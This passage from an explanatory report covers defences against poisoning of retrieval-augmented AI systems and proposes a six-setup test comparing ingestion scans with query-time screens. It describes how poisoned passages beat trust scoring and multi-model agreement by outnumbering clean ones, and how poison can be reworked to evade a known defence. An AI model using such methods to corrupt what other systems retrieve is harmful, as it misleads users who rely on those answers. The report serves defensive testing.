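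Both later layers failed because the poisoned passages outnumbered the clean ones. Poisoned passages about one false claim share a lot of words, so the trust score's consistency term gave them higher scores. On Natural Questions, this began once they made up about 21% of the retrieved set. When the models disagreed, the system then discarded the passages with the lowest trust scores, including clean ones. Using models from three companies didn't help, because all three received the same passages. When all five passages were poisoned, the models agreed 96% of the time and the attack succeeded 99% of the time.

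The injected documents in the experiment carried a label marking them as poisoned, which gave the defence an advantage. A real system that could label such documents correctly on arrival would not need the other layers.

### A fair test of the two placements

A company can't work out what running both checks adds by comparing a paper on ingestion with a paper on query-time screening. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 studies of defences for retrieval systems and found that they use incompatible measures, datasets and assumptions about the attacker. In the groups covering access control, detection of document use and resistance to manipulation, 94% to 96% of the studies report a net improvement, so success in a paper's own test is weak evidence that its defence is better than another.

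A fair test would send one set of clean and poisoned documents through a single system in six setups:

| Setup | Purpose |
|---|---|
| No check | Shows how often the attack works |
| Text classifier at ingestion | Measures the scan alone |
| The same classifier at query time | Shows the effect of moving the check |
| The same classifier in both places | Shows whether repetition helps |
| A check that needs the question, at query time | Measures the screen alone |
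| Text classifier at ingestion and the question-based check at query time | Shows whether different checks cover each other's misses |

Testers should give the scan whole documents without the target questions, and give the screen the retrieved chunks along with whatever the scan stored with them. For each poisoned document, they should record whether only the scan, only the screen, both or neither caught it, which shows how much the two checks overlap.

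Testers should use at least two versions of the poison, the original and one without construction cues such as the copied question or an unusual length. They should count how many of the altered documents the system still retrieves, since most of Kumar and Sahaym's medical poison dropped out of the results once both cues were removed. Someone who has read the defence's specification should write a third version, since reading it was enough to defeat the Ingest Guard.

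Testers should add some of the poison by editing documents after they have been scanned, and rescan on the schedule the company would actually use. They should report results for edited and new documents separately, because a single average would depend on how many edits they chose to include.

Testers have to measure false-positive rates at the thresholds the company would deploy. If the scan and the screen each flag 1% of clean documents, the pair may flag nearly 2%, so it should be compared with a single check set to flag 2%. Otherwise the pair might do better only because it blocks more documents. Testers also need enough clean documents, because a 1% rate would produce only about two false alarms in 200 documents. In 10,000 it would produce about 100, enough to measure the rate to within about 0.2 percentage points.

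The number of target questions also affects how much results vary between runs. When Mohanty and colleagues ran a pilot with ten questions, repeated runs on identical inputs gave attack success rates from 40% to 70%. With 100 questions, the results varied by at most 2.3 percentage points.

The testers can compare costs by dividing the price of scanning by the number of questions answered. Screening ten passages with AWS's prompt-attack check costs $0.0008 per question. One $800 scan of 10 million chunks, spread over a year, costs about $0.00004 per question at 50,000 questions a day and $0.0011 at 2,000 a day, before any rescans. Running both checks therefore costs about 5% more than screening alone at the busy company and more than twice as much at the quiet one.

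The test should also include questions with no attack, to count the good answers each setup loses. In *TriShieldRAG*, the second round of retrieval discarded a clean document for 11 of 100 questions when none of the retrieved passages was poisoned.
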